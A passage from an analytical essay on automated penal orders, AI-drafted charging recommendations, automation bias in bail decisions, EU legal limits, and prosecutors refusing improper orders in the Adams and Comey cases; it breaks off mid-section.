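Dutch prosecutors also used software for more serious offences. The software, BOS, calculated penalties using a set of guidelines called Polaris, but prosecutors did not use it to issue penalties without individual review. The Dutch prosecution service, the Openbaar Ministerie (2013), said it wrote guidelines for the offences where inconsistency was most noticeable, because they were either common or socially sensitive. Its *OM-beleidsregels* (2009) lists guidelines for assault, threats, trespass and discrimination, among other offences.

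Each case received sanction points based on the offence and its circumstances, and the points converted into money. If an assault scored 12 points and the injury added 6 (both invented figures), the software would propose a fine of 450 euros at the actual rate of 25 euros a point. In 2011 the Openbaar Ministerie (2010) raised the rate to 29 euros because the minister had ordered a 15 per cent increase. This increased the proposed fine for every offence in the system, taking the fine in this example to 522 euros.

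An outdated rule affects every case it applies to in the same way. BOS could mark community service as unsuitable for an assault, depending on the injury. This rule came from an old policy that anticipated a change in the law, but when the law took effect in January 2012, its restriction on community service did not cover ordinary assault. According to the Openbaar Ministerie's *Beleidsregels OM* (2012), the prosecution service removed the rule in April, and only for offences committed from then on.

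Prosecutors could depart from the proposal, and some did. For violence against certain categories of victim, the guideline raised the penalty by 200 per cent. A document on Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications site, describes how prosecutors started from that figure and adjusted it for the circumstances and the suspect. In a letter about a study of these cases, the Council for the Judiciary (Raad voor de rechtspraak, 2012) reported that after BOS's advice rose sharply in 2011, prosecutors asked for clearly lower sentences than it advised. The numbers were small, but the result differs from what Wu and Lin found in Shanghai, where prosecutors struggled to depart from the software's figure. Dutch prosecutors may have found it easier because they remembered the lower figure from before the rise.

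In 2015 the service abandoned BOS/Polaris, which it called dated. It still wanted clear principles for each offence, but it also wanted prosecutors to have the professional freedom to combine sanctions and fit them to the case (Openbaar Ministerie, 2015), and a points total leaves little room for that. Fixed amounts remained for simpler matters. A separate guideline sets no tariff for most crimes, because their circumstances need individual attention, but makes an exception for simple shoplifting (Openbaar Ministerie, 2015).

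### More Dutch penal orders, with old defects

Since February 2025, Dutch prosecutors have settled many more thefts without a judge, under a policy that makes a court summons the exception for common property crimes, beginning with simple theft. According to *Wordt vervolgd* (Frielink, Bakker and Kirkels-Vrijman, 2026), a report by the office that supervises the prosecution service, the policy also covers theft by a group, embezzlement, fraud and handling stolen goods. It could apply to the woman with the headphones if she were charged only with theft, but not if the prosecutor treated her push as part of a violent theft, which isn't on the list.

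The service made this change before it had fixed known faults in its penal orders. In 2022 the supervisors had published a study of 1,400 files, in which prosecutors mostly followed the law, but some orders described the facts or classified the offence badly, and in certain cases the finding of guilt was inadequate. Prosecutors also often failed to provide a legally required translation. The service accepted the main recommendations, but said that better descriptions and classifications needed extensive changes to its case software. In July 2024 it postponed these changes until the introduction of a new system, which it expects in 2027.

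A prosecutor could presumably learn in an afternoon to write a better description of a theft. When an office produces its orders through software, even an agreed correction may have to wait years for a new version, and until then the software keeps producing orders with the same flaw.

According to Houthoff's *OM wijzigt beleid strafbeschikking* (2025), the Council for the Judiciary objected that the policy sidelined the criminal courts and undermined the rule of law. Its chairman, Henk Naves, said the policy would in effect abolish prison sentences in tens of thousands of cases, because Dutch prosecutors can't impose prison through a penal order. The lack of a prison sentence makes a wrongful conviction less damaging, but it also means prosecutors have changed the usual punishment for theft by changing the procedure.

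### Stamped signatures in Basel

Swiss prosecutors can impose up to six months in prison through a penal order. These orders produce 92 per cent of all convictions for felonies and misdemeanours, according to *Revision des Strafbefehlsverfahrens* (Thommen, Eschle and Walser, 2023). In 2020 they accounted for 5,468 of the country's 7,232 unsuspended prison sentences.

Even in the small canton of Basel-Landschaft, prosecutors issued 23,734 penal orders in 2025, according to their *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, or nearly a hundred every working day. They brought 204 indictments that year after objections to penal orders, fewer than one for every hundred orders issued. The objection rate is higher than that, since many objections end before an indictment.

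In neighbouring Basel-Stadt, prosecutors issued more than 18,000 orders in 2020, according to Reporterpreis' *Unschuldig hinter Gittern*. The office had stopped signing orders by hand, and clerks stamped them with the prosecutor's signature instead. One stamped order, from July 2018, went to a driver accused of passing two cars on the right on a motorway. He objected, lost twice in the cantonal courts and won in the Federal Supreme Court because of the stamp.

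The prosecutors argued that a stamp was acceptable in what they called a mass business. Clerks could apply it only after the prosecutor had released the order in the case software and handed over the paper file. The Bundesgericht rejected this argument in *BGE 148 IV 445* (2022). It held that a handwritten signature confirms that the order matches what the prosecutor decided about guilt and punishment. Staff may prepare a draft, but the prosecutor has to issue and sign the order. In Basel, the prosecutor had confirmed the finished text only indirectly and had not confirmed the fees at all, because clerks added them.

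The judges also cited a 2016 decision of their own about investigators who signed orders on a prosecutor's behalf. The court had reasoned that if prosecutors are too busy to sign their orders, nobody can assume that they decide guilt and punishment in each case. The same reasoning would apply to an office that let software issue orders because its prosecutors were too busy, but it would not prevent software from drafting every order.

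The court declared the driver's order invalid but not void. A void order has no legal effect and every authority must disregard it at any time, so declaring the order void could have undone all the other stamped convictions. An invalid order is set aside only if someone challenges it. Drivers who had paid their stamped orders without challenging them therefore stayed convicted, although no prosecutor had signed those orders either.

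The prosecutor in the motorway case also could not repair the order by personally signing the letter that sent it to court. The judges might have accepted that if she had forgotten to sign the order, but her office regularly omitted signatures. In a later Bundesgericht case, a prosecutor could not cure the defect by signing a copy nearly a year after clerks had stamped the order.

### Papers that no prosecutor reads again

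Under England's Single Justice Procedure, one magistrate decides a minor case on written papers, without a hearing, and can convict a defendant who never replied. The prosecutor may be a public body or a private company. In March 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Consultation on the oversight and regulation of private prosecutors* proposed reforms, citing misuse of the procedure by some train companies. The Bar Council's *Private prosecution safeguards must be put in place* said this had led to miscarriages of justice.

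One weakness is that useful information can arrive after the prosecutor has stopped looking at the case. Suppose a woman receives a notice for driving without insurance and replies that she was in hospital when the policy lapsed. Her letter goes to the magistrate, who can reduce the penalty, but the prosecutor, who might drop the case, may never see it. The Justice Gap reports that the government proposed requiring private prosecutors to consider such explanations before going ahead. The proposal followed a long campaign by the journalist Tristan Kirk, who reported that many prosecutions were unlawful or not in the public interest.

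In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, prosecutors reportedly do not read misdemeanour cases before charges are filed. Besiki Luka Kutateladze, a researcher who works with prosecutors' offices, wrote in a Gordon Institute opinion piece, *AI Is Here to Stay. Prosecutors Should Adopt Its Metrics Prowess*, that all misdemeanours there are "filed automatically with the courts", bypassing the state's attorney. The piece gives no source or number of cases, and there seems to be no published study that confirms the claim for every misdemeanour. The word "automatically" is also misleading, because Kutateladze is describing police who file charges directly, not a computer that chooses them.

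He suggests using AI to find cases that prosecutors should dismiss, since even an imperfect check would be better than none. This is reasonable if a prosecutor then reads the files the software flags. But the office would still not read the unflagged files, and might find that easier to defend.

### Why assault and fraud are harder

Speeding suits bulk charging because there is little to judge. The offence depends on the vehicle, the place and the speed, and the driver's intentions hardly matter. Officials can therefore set the penalty in advance. The penalty is low enough that many people would rather pay than argue, and a mistake does limited harm. The outcome stands unless the accused objects, so the authorities need to prove their case only when someone does.

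An assault involves many more facts. Two men outside a bar may both have bruises and each claim that the other swung first. Somebody has to decide whom to believe, and whether one was defending himself, before any tariff can apply. A tariff can still cover assault. Under the Dutch points system, BOS could calculate the penalty once a person had entered the injury and other details, but it could not determine who started the fight.

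Intent is also hard to establish in fraud cases. A seller who takes 80 euros for a concert ticket and never sends it may have meant to cheat the buyer, or may have lost the ticket and spent the money. The bank transfer looks the same in both cases. Losses also range from the price of a ticket to somebody's life savings, so a short table of penalties would fit badly. Dutch prosecutors may now use penal orders for fraud, but they still have to establish guilt in each case, and supervisors found weaknesses there, among other places.

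Lawmakers can allow heavier penalties, as Switzerland does with prison sentences. But heavier penalties may reduce the work saved, because people have more reason to object to them. Thommen and colleagues found objections to 11 per cent of orders for felonies and misdemeanours, compared with about 4 per cent in an earlier Swiss study that also counted petty offences. The two studies covered different places and years, so the seriousness of the offences may not explain all of the difference.

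Shoplifting falls somewhere in between. The footage and the price of the headphones are easy to record, and a Dutch office has a tariff for simple cases. But the woman says she forgot she was holding them. Unless she objected, a fixed fine would settle her case without anyone deciding whether that was true.

### What silence means

In a document published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the Dutch prosecution service defends penal orders as a fast procedure with suitable safeguards, which leaves judges free for cases serious enough to need them. It describes the prosecutor as a magistrate responsible for establishing guilt. Fixed tariffs also have the advantage that a surgeon and a cleaner caught driving at the same speed receive the same fine, however well either can argue, although the cleaner will find it harder to pay.

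The right to object is the most important part of this defence. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted penal orders provided the accused can then obtain a full court review. Under Swiss law, the order is only a proposed judgment that needs the accused's consent. The defence lawyer Zihlmann (2022), in *Der Strafbefehlsprozess*, points out that anyone who gives up a trial must do so unmistakably, freely and with full information; a person who never opened the letter has not met any of these conditions.

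The best evidence on how often that happens comes from *Heimliche Verurteilungen* (Mattmann, Eschle and colleagues, 2021), which examined about 3,100 Swiss files on felonies and misdemeanours from 2014 to 2017. Prosecutors handed over only 1.6 per cent of the orders in person. In 10 per cent of cases, the accused never received the order but the authorities treated it as delivered, most often because a registered letter had gone uncollected for seven days. That share ranged from 0.8 per cent in the canton of Neuchâtel to 26 per cent in St Gallen, so local practice seems to explain much of it.

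Of the people who actually received their penal order, 12.1 per cent objected, compared with 2.4 per cent of those whom the authorities merely deemed to have received it. Mattmann and colleagues conclude that many in the second group learned of their conviction too late or not at all. Some of them might not have objected anyway, since people who ignore registered letters may also ignore penal orders. But if both groups were equally inclined to object, the roughly 310 people in the study who were deemed to have received their orders would have filed about 37 objections, rather than about 7, had they actually received them. The difference of 30 is about one per cent of all orders in the sample, which was drawn from just over 100,000 orders in four cantons. At that rate, around 1,000 people there may have lost a chance to object that they would have used.

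Some orders were delivered to the prosecutors themselves. According to a press account republished by the University of Zurich, border guards stopped a foreign suspect near Basel in the winter of 2019 and gave him a form on which he could name a contact in Switzerland or have his official mail sent to an employee of the prosecutor's office. He knew nobody in Switzerland, so he chose the employee. In the Swiss sample, 3 per cent of orders were delivered to the prosecution in this way, and delivery there can start the ten-day period for an objection.

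People who do receive the order may not understand it. Thommen and colleagues found that 92 per cent of the accused had no lawyer, and that in a quarter of cases neither the police nor the prosecutor had interviewed them. Of those who had needed an interpreter at the police interview, 82 per cent received no translation of the verdict and penalty. Under a 2022 reform, Swiss prosecutors must interview the accused before imposing a prison sentence that the person will have to serve. But Parliament refused to extend the deadline for objections to 30 days because it wanted to keep proceedings quick. Thommen and colleagues reply that the right to a speedy procedure is meant to spare the accused a long ordeal, rather than to serve the public's interest in short trials.

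Software could prevent some of these failures. The police file already shows when an interpreter attended an interview, so a case system could block the order until someone attaches a translation. The Dutch measures that Frielink and colleagues reviewed include a block of this kind in the case software for offences that carry more than six years in prison.

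## Whether a prosecutor's approval keeps the decision human

Almost every prosecutor's office that uses software says a human makes the final decision. In Norfolk, Ramin Fatehi described himself and his office as the safeguards. In Shanghai, prosecutors will click a button to confirm what the language model has drafted. Such approval protects a suspect only if the prosecutor would notice and reject a bad recommendation. Most of the evidence on whether officials do this comes from judges setting bail, because American courts were using risk scores well before companies sold software that drafts charges.

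### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment in what was apparently the first randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who decide on release at a first hearing saw the scores and a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. They chose between a signature bond, which requires no payment, and cash bail, which requires a deposit.

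The recommendations influenced the commissioners only modestly. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports, for example, that people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest received a signature bond in 45 per cent of cases when the commissioner could see the score and in 58 per cent when it was hidden. Most of the difference was cash bail of $500 or less.

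These changes had no measurable effect on later outcomes. New criminal activity followed in 28 per cent of cases with the score and 27 per cent without it, and missed hearings, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score predicted risk poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. They also estimate that the type of bail would have changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested.

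Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used interim data on 1,891 cases from the same trial to measure how often the judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation. The two differed in 30.1 per cent of cases when the judge could not see the recommendation and in 24.5 per cent when the judge could. Showing the recommendation therefore led to agreement in about one more case in 18, but it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. The recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge, mainly because they would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge.

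So this judge did not automatically follow the scores, but others might. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that an earlier analysis of the trial looked at only one judge. Interview studies cited in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that some court officials use risk scores much more than others. In Dane County the prosecution and defence also saw the scores, so some of the effect may have come from a prosecutor who saw a score of 5 and argued harder for cash bail.

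### Sharing the blame in Kentucky

A recommendation can influence an official even when it contains no new information. Albright (2025) showed this in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. From June 2011, the state also recommended against money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, without changing how it calculated the risk.

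Decisions without money bail then rose by about 50 per cent in those cases, compared with high-risk cases, for which there was no new recommendation. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of the rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she attributed to the recommendation itself a 30 to 40 per cent increase in cases close to the high-risk line. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, although judges could easily have recognised these people as low-risk without a formula.

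Albright's explanation is that judges have less to lose from a mistake when they follow a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation.

Kentucky's judges rejected most of the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac, in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations, but it rose by four, from 63 to 67 per cent. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

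The two findings are compatible. In a hypothetical example, a tool recommends waiving money bail for 100 defendants, and the judge waives it for 36 of them, up from 24 before. Lenient decisions have risen by half, but the judge still overrules the recommendation 64 times. Releases can also change less than bail decisions do, because some defendants pay money bail and go home.

If prosecutors react to blame in the same way, the effect of a charging tool would depend on what it recommends. A prosecutor who drops a case risks a scandal if the suspect later hurts somebody, so a tool that recommended dropping weak cases might make prosecutors more willing to do so. A tool that tended to recommend prosecution, like the model Pulvino and colleagues tested, would give prosecutors an excuse for a choice that already felt safer.

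### Overruling good advice

A human who often disagrees with the software isn't necessarily catching its mistakes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who frequently overrode a risk algorithm when deciding whom to release before trial. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 per cent of defendants, for example, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had chosen which 70 per cent to release. Matching the rates meant that judges did not look less accurate merely because they were stricter or more lenient than the algorithm.

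Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for similar-looking defendants, but seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk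 defendants.

In Dane County the judge did better than the recommendations, whereas most judges in this city did worse than the algorithm. The two studies covered different places and tools, and they also made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues assessed the Dane County recommendations without adjusting them. These were harsher than the judge's decisions, so they led to many unnecessary demands for cash. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness before comparing accuracy. This adjustment matters because an algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend detaining too many of them.

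Public scrutiny doesn't seem to stop officials from deferring to an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Missed hearings and new arrests hardly changed. Most American chief prosecutors also face elections, so a tool that recommended charges might influence them more just before an election than after it.

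### From judges to prosecutors

No published experiment appears to have given prosecutors AI advice on charging and measured how they responded. Wu and Lin's fieldwork in Shanghai, where prosecutors found it hard to depart from a suggested sentence, comes closest but does not measure the size of the effect. Such an experiment would be feasible, since researchers have already given American prosecutors invented cases to test for racial bias. Researchers could give half the participants a police report and the other half the same report with an AI-written memo, and include errors in some of the memos.

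Automation bias could well be stronger in charging than in bail. A bail judge normally hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, while a prosecutor may read a charging memo alone. The memo also supplies reasons for a decision and an account of the evidence, whereas a judge given a risk score still has to find the reasons.

Prosecutors can ask the police for more evidence and take longer to decide than a bail judge, who often has only a few minutes. Laboratory studies also suggest that people don't automatically follow an algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites one study in which participants changed their predictions in 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. But it also cites an assessment that found a serious risk of bias in more than half of the studies assessed, so laboratory evidence is a weak basis for predicting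 how prosecutors in a busy office will act.

According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), earlier studies found that having to account for a decision to other people can reduce over-reliance on software, while complex tasks and time pressure can increase it. An office that buys software to save time may therefore make its prosecutors less likely to check the software's output.

### Less than five minutes per file

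A prosecutor who reviews 100 recommended charges in an eight-hour day, without breaks, has 4.8 minutes for each. In the headphones case, that is enough time to read the guard's statement and the interview note and watch a 40-second clip, but not to search two hours of footage for a phone.

Now suppose the software makes 10,000 recommendations and 5 per cent of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 40 per cent of the 500 errors, they correct 200 and leave 300 people with the wrong charge. Reviewers can also change a correct recommendation into a wrong one, as many of the bail judges did. With N recommendations, an error rate e, a share c of errors caught and a share w of correct recommendations spoiled, the number of wrong decisions is

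N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w]

The table applies this formula to four invented groups of reviewers.

| Reviewers | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Recommendations approved | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 500 |
| Catch 40 per cent of errors | 200 | 0 | 98% | 300 |
| Catch 40 per cent, but spoil 2 per cent of the rest | 200 | 190 | 96.1% | 490 |
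| Make no mistakes | 500 | 0 | 95% | 0 |

The third group approves almost the same share of recommendations as the perfect reviewers, yet it leaves nearly as many wrong decisions uncorrected as people who approve everything. So an office can't tell from an approval rate alone whether its prosecutors are reviewing the files properly, because a rate close to 100 per cent could mean either that the software is excellent or that prosecutors aren't reading the files.

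More accurate software would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be harder to catch. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a prosecutor who reviews 100 files a day would see about five wrong recommendations daily. At 0.5 per cent, the prosecutor would see about one every two days and have little practice in spotting them.

### European rules on human decisions

Under Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 data-protection law, police and prosecutors may not base a decision "solely" on automated processing if the decision harms a person legally or significantly affects them. The exception is when a law authorises such decisions with suitable safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

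Charging decisions might count as solely automated even if a prosecutor approved them, for example if the prosecutor approved 100 a day without opening a file. In a 2023 case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted a similar rule on solely automated decisions in the EU's general data-protection law. It held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a charging recommendation that prosecutors nearly always approve, but the case concerned loans, not prosecutions.

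Article 11 also allows for the automated fines described earlier. A legislature can authorise them, and a driver who objects can have an official review the file.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a narrower ban, on using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban exempts AI that helps a human assess whether somebody was involved in a crime, as long as that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. A tool that reads the guard's statement and proposes a theft charge would probably be lawful, since it starts from something the woman allegedly did.

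The Act also classifies some permitted systems as high-risk and imposes duties on their makers and users. Its law-enforcement category includes tools that prosecutors use to evaluate the reliability of evidence, and tools that predict reoffending without relying on profiling alone. Software that checks a file for contradictions between statements would probably fall into this category.

That category doesn't list choosing the charge. A separate entry covers AI that helps a "judicial authority" interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. Charge prediction fits that description well, but it's unclear whether prosecutors are judicial authorities. French prosecutors belong to the magistracy. In 2019, the Court of Justice refused to treat German prosecutors as judicial authorities who could issue European arrest warrants, because ministers could instruct them in individual cases. If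 the courts interpreted the AI Act in the same way, the same charge-prediction software might be high-risk in France but not in Germany.

A developer may also argue that its product is exempt because it only performs a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision, though this exemption doesn't cover products that profile people. The argument would suit a transcription tool but would be weak for a tool whose "first draft" already recommends a charge.

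The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits and disregard its output. The system's design must help them stay aware of automation bias, and offices must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum time for a review, and a prosecutor with 4.8 minutes per file could be well aware of automation bias and still miss the phone call. The EU has postponed these duties for systems of this kind until December 2027.

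National rules add little detail so far. In Denmark, prosecutors may use general AI tools to predict case outcomes, but not to make decisions or promote consistency between them. Latvia's prosecutors may never rely solely on AI, but their office is building a tool to promote consistency, a use Denmark prohibits. The Consultative Council of European Prosecutors concludes that the use of AI in prosecution remains under-regulated.

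### Signatures and guidance in the United States

In the United States, Rule 7 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure requires an attorney for the government to sign an indictment. The rule makes clear who is responsible, but it sets no minimum for how much of the file that person must have read. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court demanded somewhat more when it rejected Basel's stamped orders, because it treated a signature as confirming that the decision was the prosecutor's own.

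Courts sometimes discipline prosecutors who sign bad AI-generated work. *Prosecutors Urgently Need AI Expertise, Guidance, and Tools* (National Law Review, 2026), an opinion piece by an elected prosecutor in Texas, reports that Georgia's supreme court suspended a prosecutor from practising before it for six months. Her misuse of AI had led to fake and misleading citations in a ruling in a murder case, so a judge had missed the errors too. As in Nevada County, anyone who looked up the citations could discover the mistake. It would be much harder to prove that a prosecutor had approved a plausible charge without thinking about it.

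Professional guidance is stricter than the signature rule but not binding. The National Best Practices Committee's *Integrating AI* (2025) starts by telling prosecutors to understand the legal and ethical implications of generative AI and to find out how their offices already use it. Wallace (2026), in *Hardwiring Justice*, sets out limits for charging. AI may flag inconsistencies or help to manage the workload, but it may not determine charges, recommend enhancements by default, or drive declinations without human review. (An enhancement is an allegation that increases the possible sentence.)

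Wallace warns that a prosecutor can't defend a mistake by saying "the system recommended it", but Albright's results suggest that officials may feel safer following a recommendation. A rule that keeps responsibility with the prosecutor will change behaviour only if somebody looks into the mistakes. That would usually be a supervisor, who may be using the same software.

### What the defence can find out

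A defence lawyer who doesn't know that software recommended a charge can hardly ask how carefully the prosecutor checked it. Latvian prosecutors must tell the court and the defence when they use AI. Prosecutors in Luxembourg use Microsoft's Copilot to structure and analyse documents, but don't tell the court or the defence. Slovak prosecutors don't disclose their use of AI either, on the grounds that they use it only for tasks such as research and translation. But even document analysis can affect a charge without anyone regarding it as part of the decision.

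In the United States, federal discovery rules generally protect internal documents that government lawyers make while preparing a case. An AI-drafted charging memo would probably count as such a document once a prosecutor had adopted it. But the Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, as the Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). If the software in the headphones case found footage of the woman on her phone, the defence should receive the footage. It is much less clear whether the defence should also learn that the software had recommended dropping the case, because a recommendation is an opinion about the evidence.

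Wallace advises prosecutors to be ready to explain any meaningful influence of AI on charging to supervisors, courts and, "where required", the defence. He doesn't identify a general rule that requires an explanation to the defence. The Justice Speakers Institute, which published his article, also recommends that prosecutors document their use of AI in casework, partly to answer questions during discovery. An office that follows this advice can at least respond to a judge who asks, as the Maricopa County commissioner did, what the software contributed.

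### Making prosecutors decide for themselves

The most direct protection against anchoring is to form a view before seeing the software's advice, as Wu and Lin proposed for judges in Shanghai. A prosecutor would read the evidence and record a provisional decision with a reason before opening the recommendation, which could still reveal something the prosecutor had missed.

There seems to be no trial of this design with prosecutors and AI advice. California's race-blind reviews show that offices can collect a first decision in large numbers of cases. They also give some reason to think prosecutors won't simply stick to it, since those in the San Francisco pilot reversed about a third of their initial decisions after reading the full file. But they were responding to new evidence and might react differently to a recommendation.

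The design also removes much of the time saved. If the prosecutor has to read the whole file first, a drafting tool saves only writing time, and if the prosecutor reads an AI summary instead, the first view isn't independent. An office could limit the lost time by using the procedure only where a mistake would do serious harm, or for a random share of cases. In a stricter version, the prosecutor and the software would produce separate decisions, and a second prosecutor would settle any disagreement. But nobody would review the cases in which both made the same mistake, such as relying on an inaccurate police report.

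Written reasons are a less demanding safeguard, but they can make matters worse if an office requires them only for disagreement, as Shanghai's does for departures from the police's recommendation, because agreeing then takes less work. Requiring a reason for both choices would remove that incentive. A useful form would require prosecutors to cite the best evidence against their decision and its location in the file. A prosecutor who has to identify the best evidence that the woman forgot about the headphones is more likely to open the interview note than one who only has to tick "agree".

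The studies cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* offer indirect support, since people who had to justify themselves to others showed less automation bias. None of the studies tested this kind of form with prosecutors. The form would also be worthless if the software filled it in, and a language model could do that convincingly in a few seconds.

Random audits would show whether any of this works. A senior prosecutor would read a sample of approved files in full, without seeing the recommendation or the first prosecutor's decision, and then compare the results. The sample has to be large enough to catch infrequent errors. In the second row of the table, prosecutors approved 9,800 recommendations, and 300 of them, about 3 per cent, were wrong. An audit of 50 approved files would have about a one-in-five chance of finding no errors. An audit of 200 would find about six on average. If each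 file took an hour, the larger audit would take 200 hours, a modest amount for an office with 10,000 cases.

Telling prosecutors how their cases turned out could help them learn when to trust the software. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites research in which people who were told the correct answer after each case became better at judging their own accuracy and the AI's. There is no such evidence from charging, where the correct answer is often disputed. A bail judge can eventually learn whether a released defendant returned to court, but a theft charge may end in a guilty plea whether or not the defendant meant to steal. Feedback on charging decisions would therefore have to come from colleagues who had read the same file, and they might disagree too.

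An office could get a clearer idea of whether its prosecutors catch wrong recommendations by planting some in closed files. Experienced prosecutors would first agree that the recommendations were wrong, and other prosecutors would then review the files at their usual speed. If the reviewers caught only 40 per cent of the errors, the office would know this before any suspect faced a wrong charge.

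## What happens to prosecutors' refusal when software does the work

An office can test whether its prosecutors notice the software's mistakes by planting wrong recommendations in closed files, but this won't show whether they would refuse a superior's order to bring a bad charge or drop a good case. Federal prosecutors in the United States have come under this kind of pressure several times since early 2025, and court records show in unusual detail what happened when they refused. No report suggests that AI played any part, but the cases are still a good test of an argument about AI and political power. The argument is that leaders need many people to carry out some improper orders, and software reduces that number. Leaders can then choose the few who remain for loyalty, so refusal will stop fewer improper orders than it does now.

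### The order to drop the Adams case

In September 2024 a grand jury charged Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, with bribery, fraud and soliciting campaign money from foreigners. On 10 February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, told Danielle Sassoon, the head of the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan, to dismiss the case. The fullest account of what followed is the trial judge's opinion, Ho (2025), in *United States of America v. Eric Adams*. Bove said that the timing of the charges and the later conduct of Sassoon's predecessor had damaged the case's integrity, and that the prosecution was keeping Adams from helping with immigration enforcement. He wrote that he had not assessed the evidence. The dismissal was to be "without prejudice", meaning the government could bring the charges again, and he wanted the office to review the case after that November's mayoral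 election.

Sassoon refused, telling Attorney General Pam Bondi in *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025) that she was confident Adams had committed the crimes and could not argue for dismissal in good faith. She described his lawyers' approach as an improper offer to help with immigration enforcement in exchange for dropping his case. Adams and his lawyers denied offering such a trade.

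Bove accepted her resignation the next day (*Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III*, 2025). He also put two of her prosecutors on leave and moved the case to Washington, where five lawyers who worked in or supervised the department's anti-corruption section resigned. According to news reports that Ho cites, Bove gave the section's remaining lawyers an hour on 14 February to decide who would file the motion, and one agreed. The motion went to court that evening with three signatures, including Bove's.

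At least seven lawyers had resigned by then, delaying the motion by four days at most. Their refusal had more effect in court. Outside groups attached Sassoon's letter to their briefs, and Ho quoted it at length. He found no evidence for the department's first reason and wrote of the second that everything "smacks of a bargain". In April he dismissed the case with prejudice, so the government could no longer use those charges to pressure the mayor. The refusals may not have determined that outcome, because Adams had also asked for a permanent dismissal and the department had not opposed him. But they gave the judge and the public an inside account of how the department had reached its decision.

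Judge Dale Ho could not keep the prosecution going, because no court can force the Justice Department to prosecute someone. According to emptywheel's *Judge Dale Ho Upends Emil Bove’s Weaponization*, he also reasoned that rejecting the motion would be futile, since he would have to dismiss the case 70 days later under the speedy-trial rules.

A refusal had a similar effect in October 1973, when Attorney General Elliot Richardson and his deputy would not carry out President Nixon's order to fire the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. Robert Bork, the next in line, fired him, but the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new special prosecutor.

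Bove's letter also contains a serious argument against refusal. He wrote that Sassoon had wrongly claimed a right to interpret the Constitution in conflict with the policies of an elected president and a Senate-confirmed attorney general. In most disputes, a superior who makes this argument is right. A prosecutor who thinks shoplifters deserve prison should still follow an elected district attorney's policy of diverting them. The argument is weaker when the order concerns one named person and is given for reasons unrelated to the case. Ho could find no earlier example of the government dropping charges against an elected official so that he could help with federal policy.

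### One willing prosecutor in Virginia

Seven months later, prosecutors in Virginia resisted pressure to bring charges. Erik Siebert, the interim US attorney for the state's eastern district, left in September 2025 amid demands that he charge two of President Trump's adversaries, New York attorney general Letitia James and former FBI director James Comey. His successor, Lindsey Halligan, had been Trump's personal lawyer and had never worked as a prosecutor. According to Law&Crime's *Comey catches DOJ saying one thing to bury Jack Smith's report*, career prosecutors had opposed the charges and the time limit for charging Comey was about to expire. Halligan went before both grand juries alone, and only she signed the indictments. Comey was charged over his testimony to Congress and James over a mortgage. Both denied wrongdoing.

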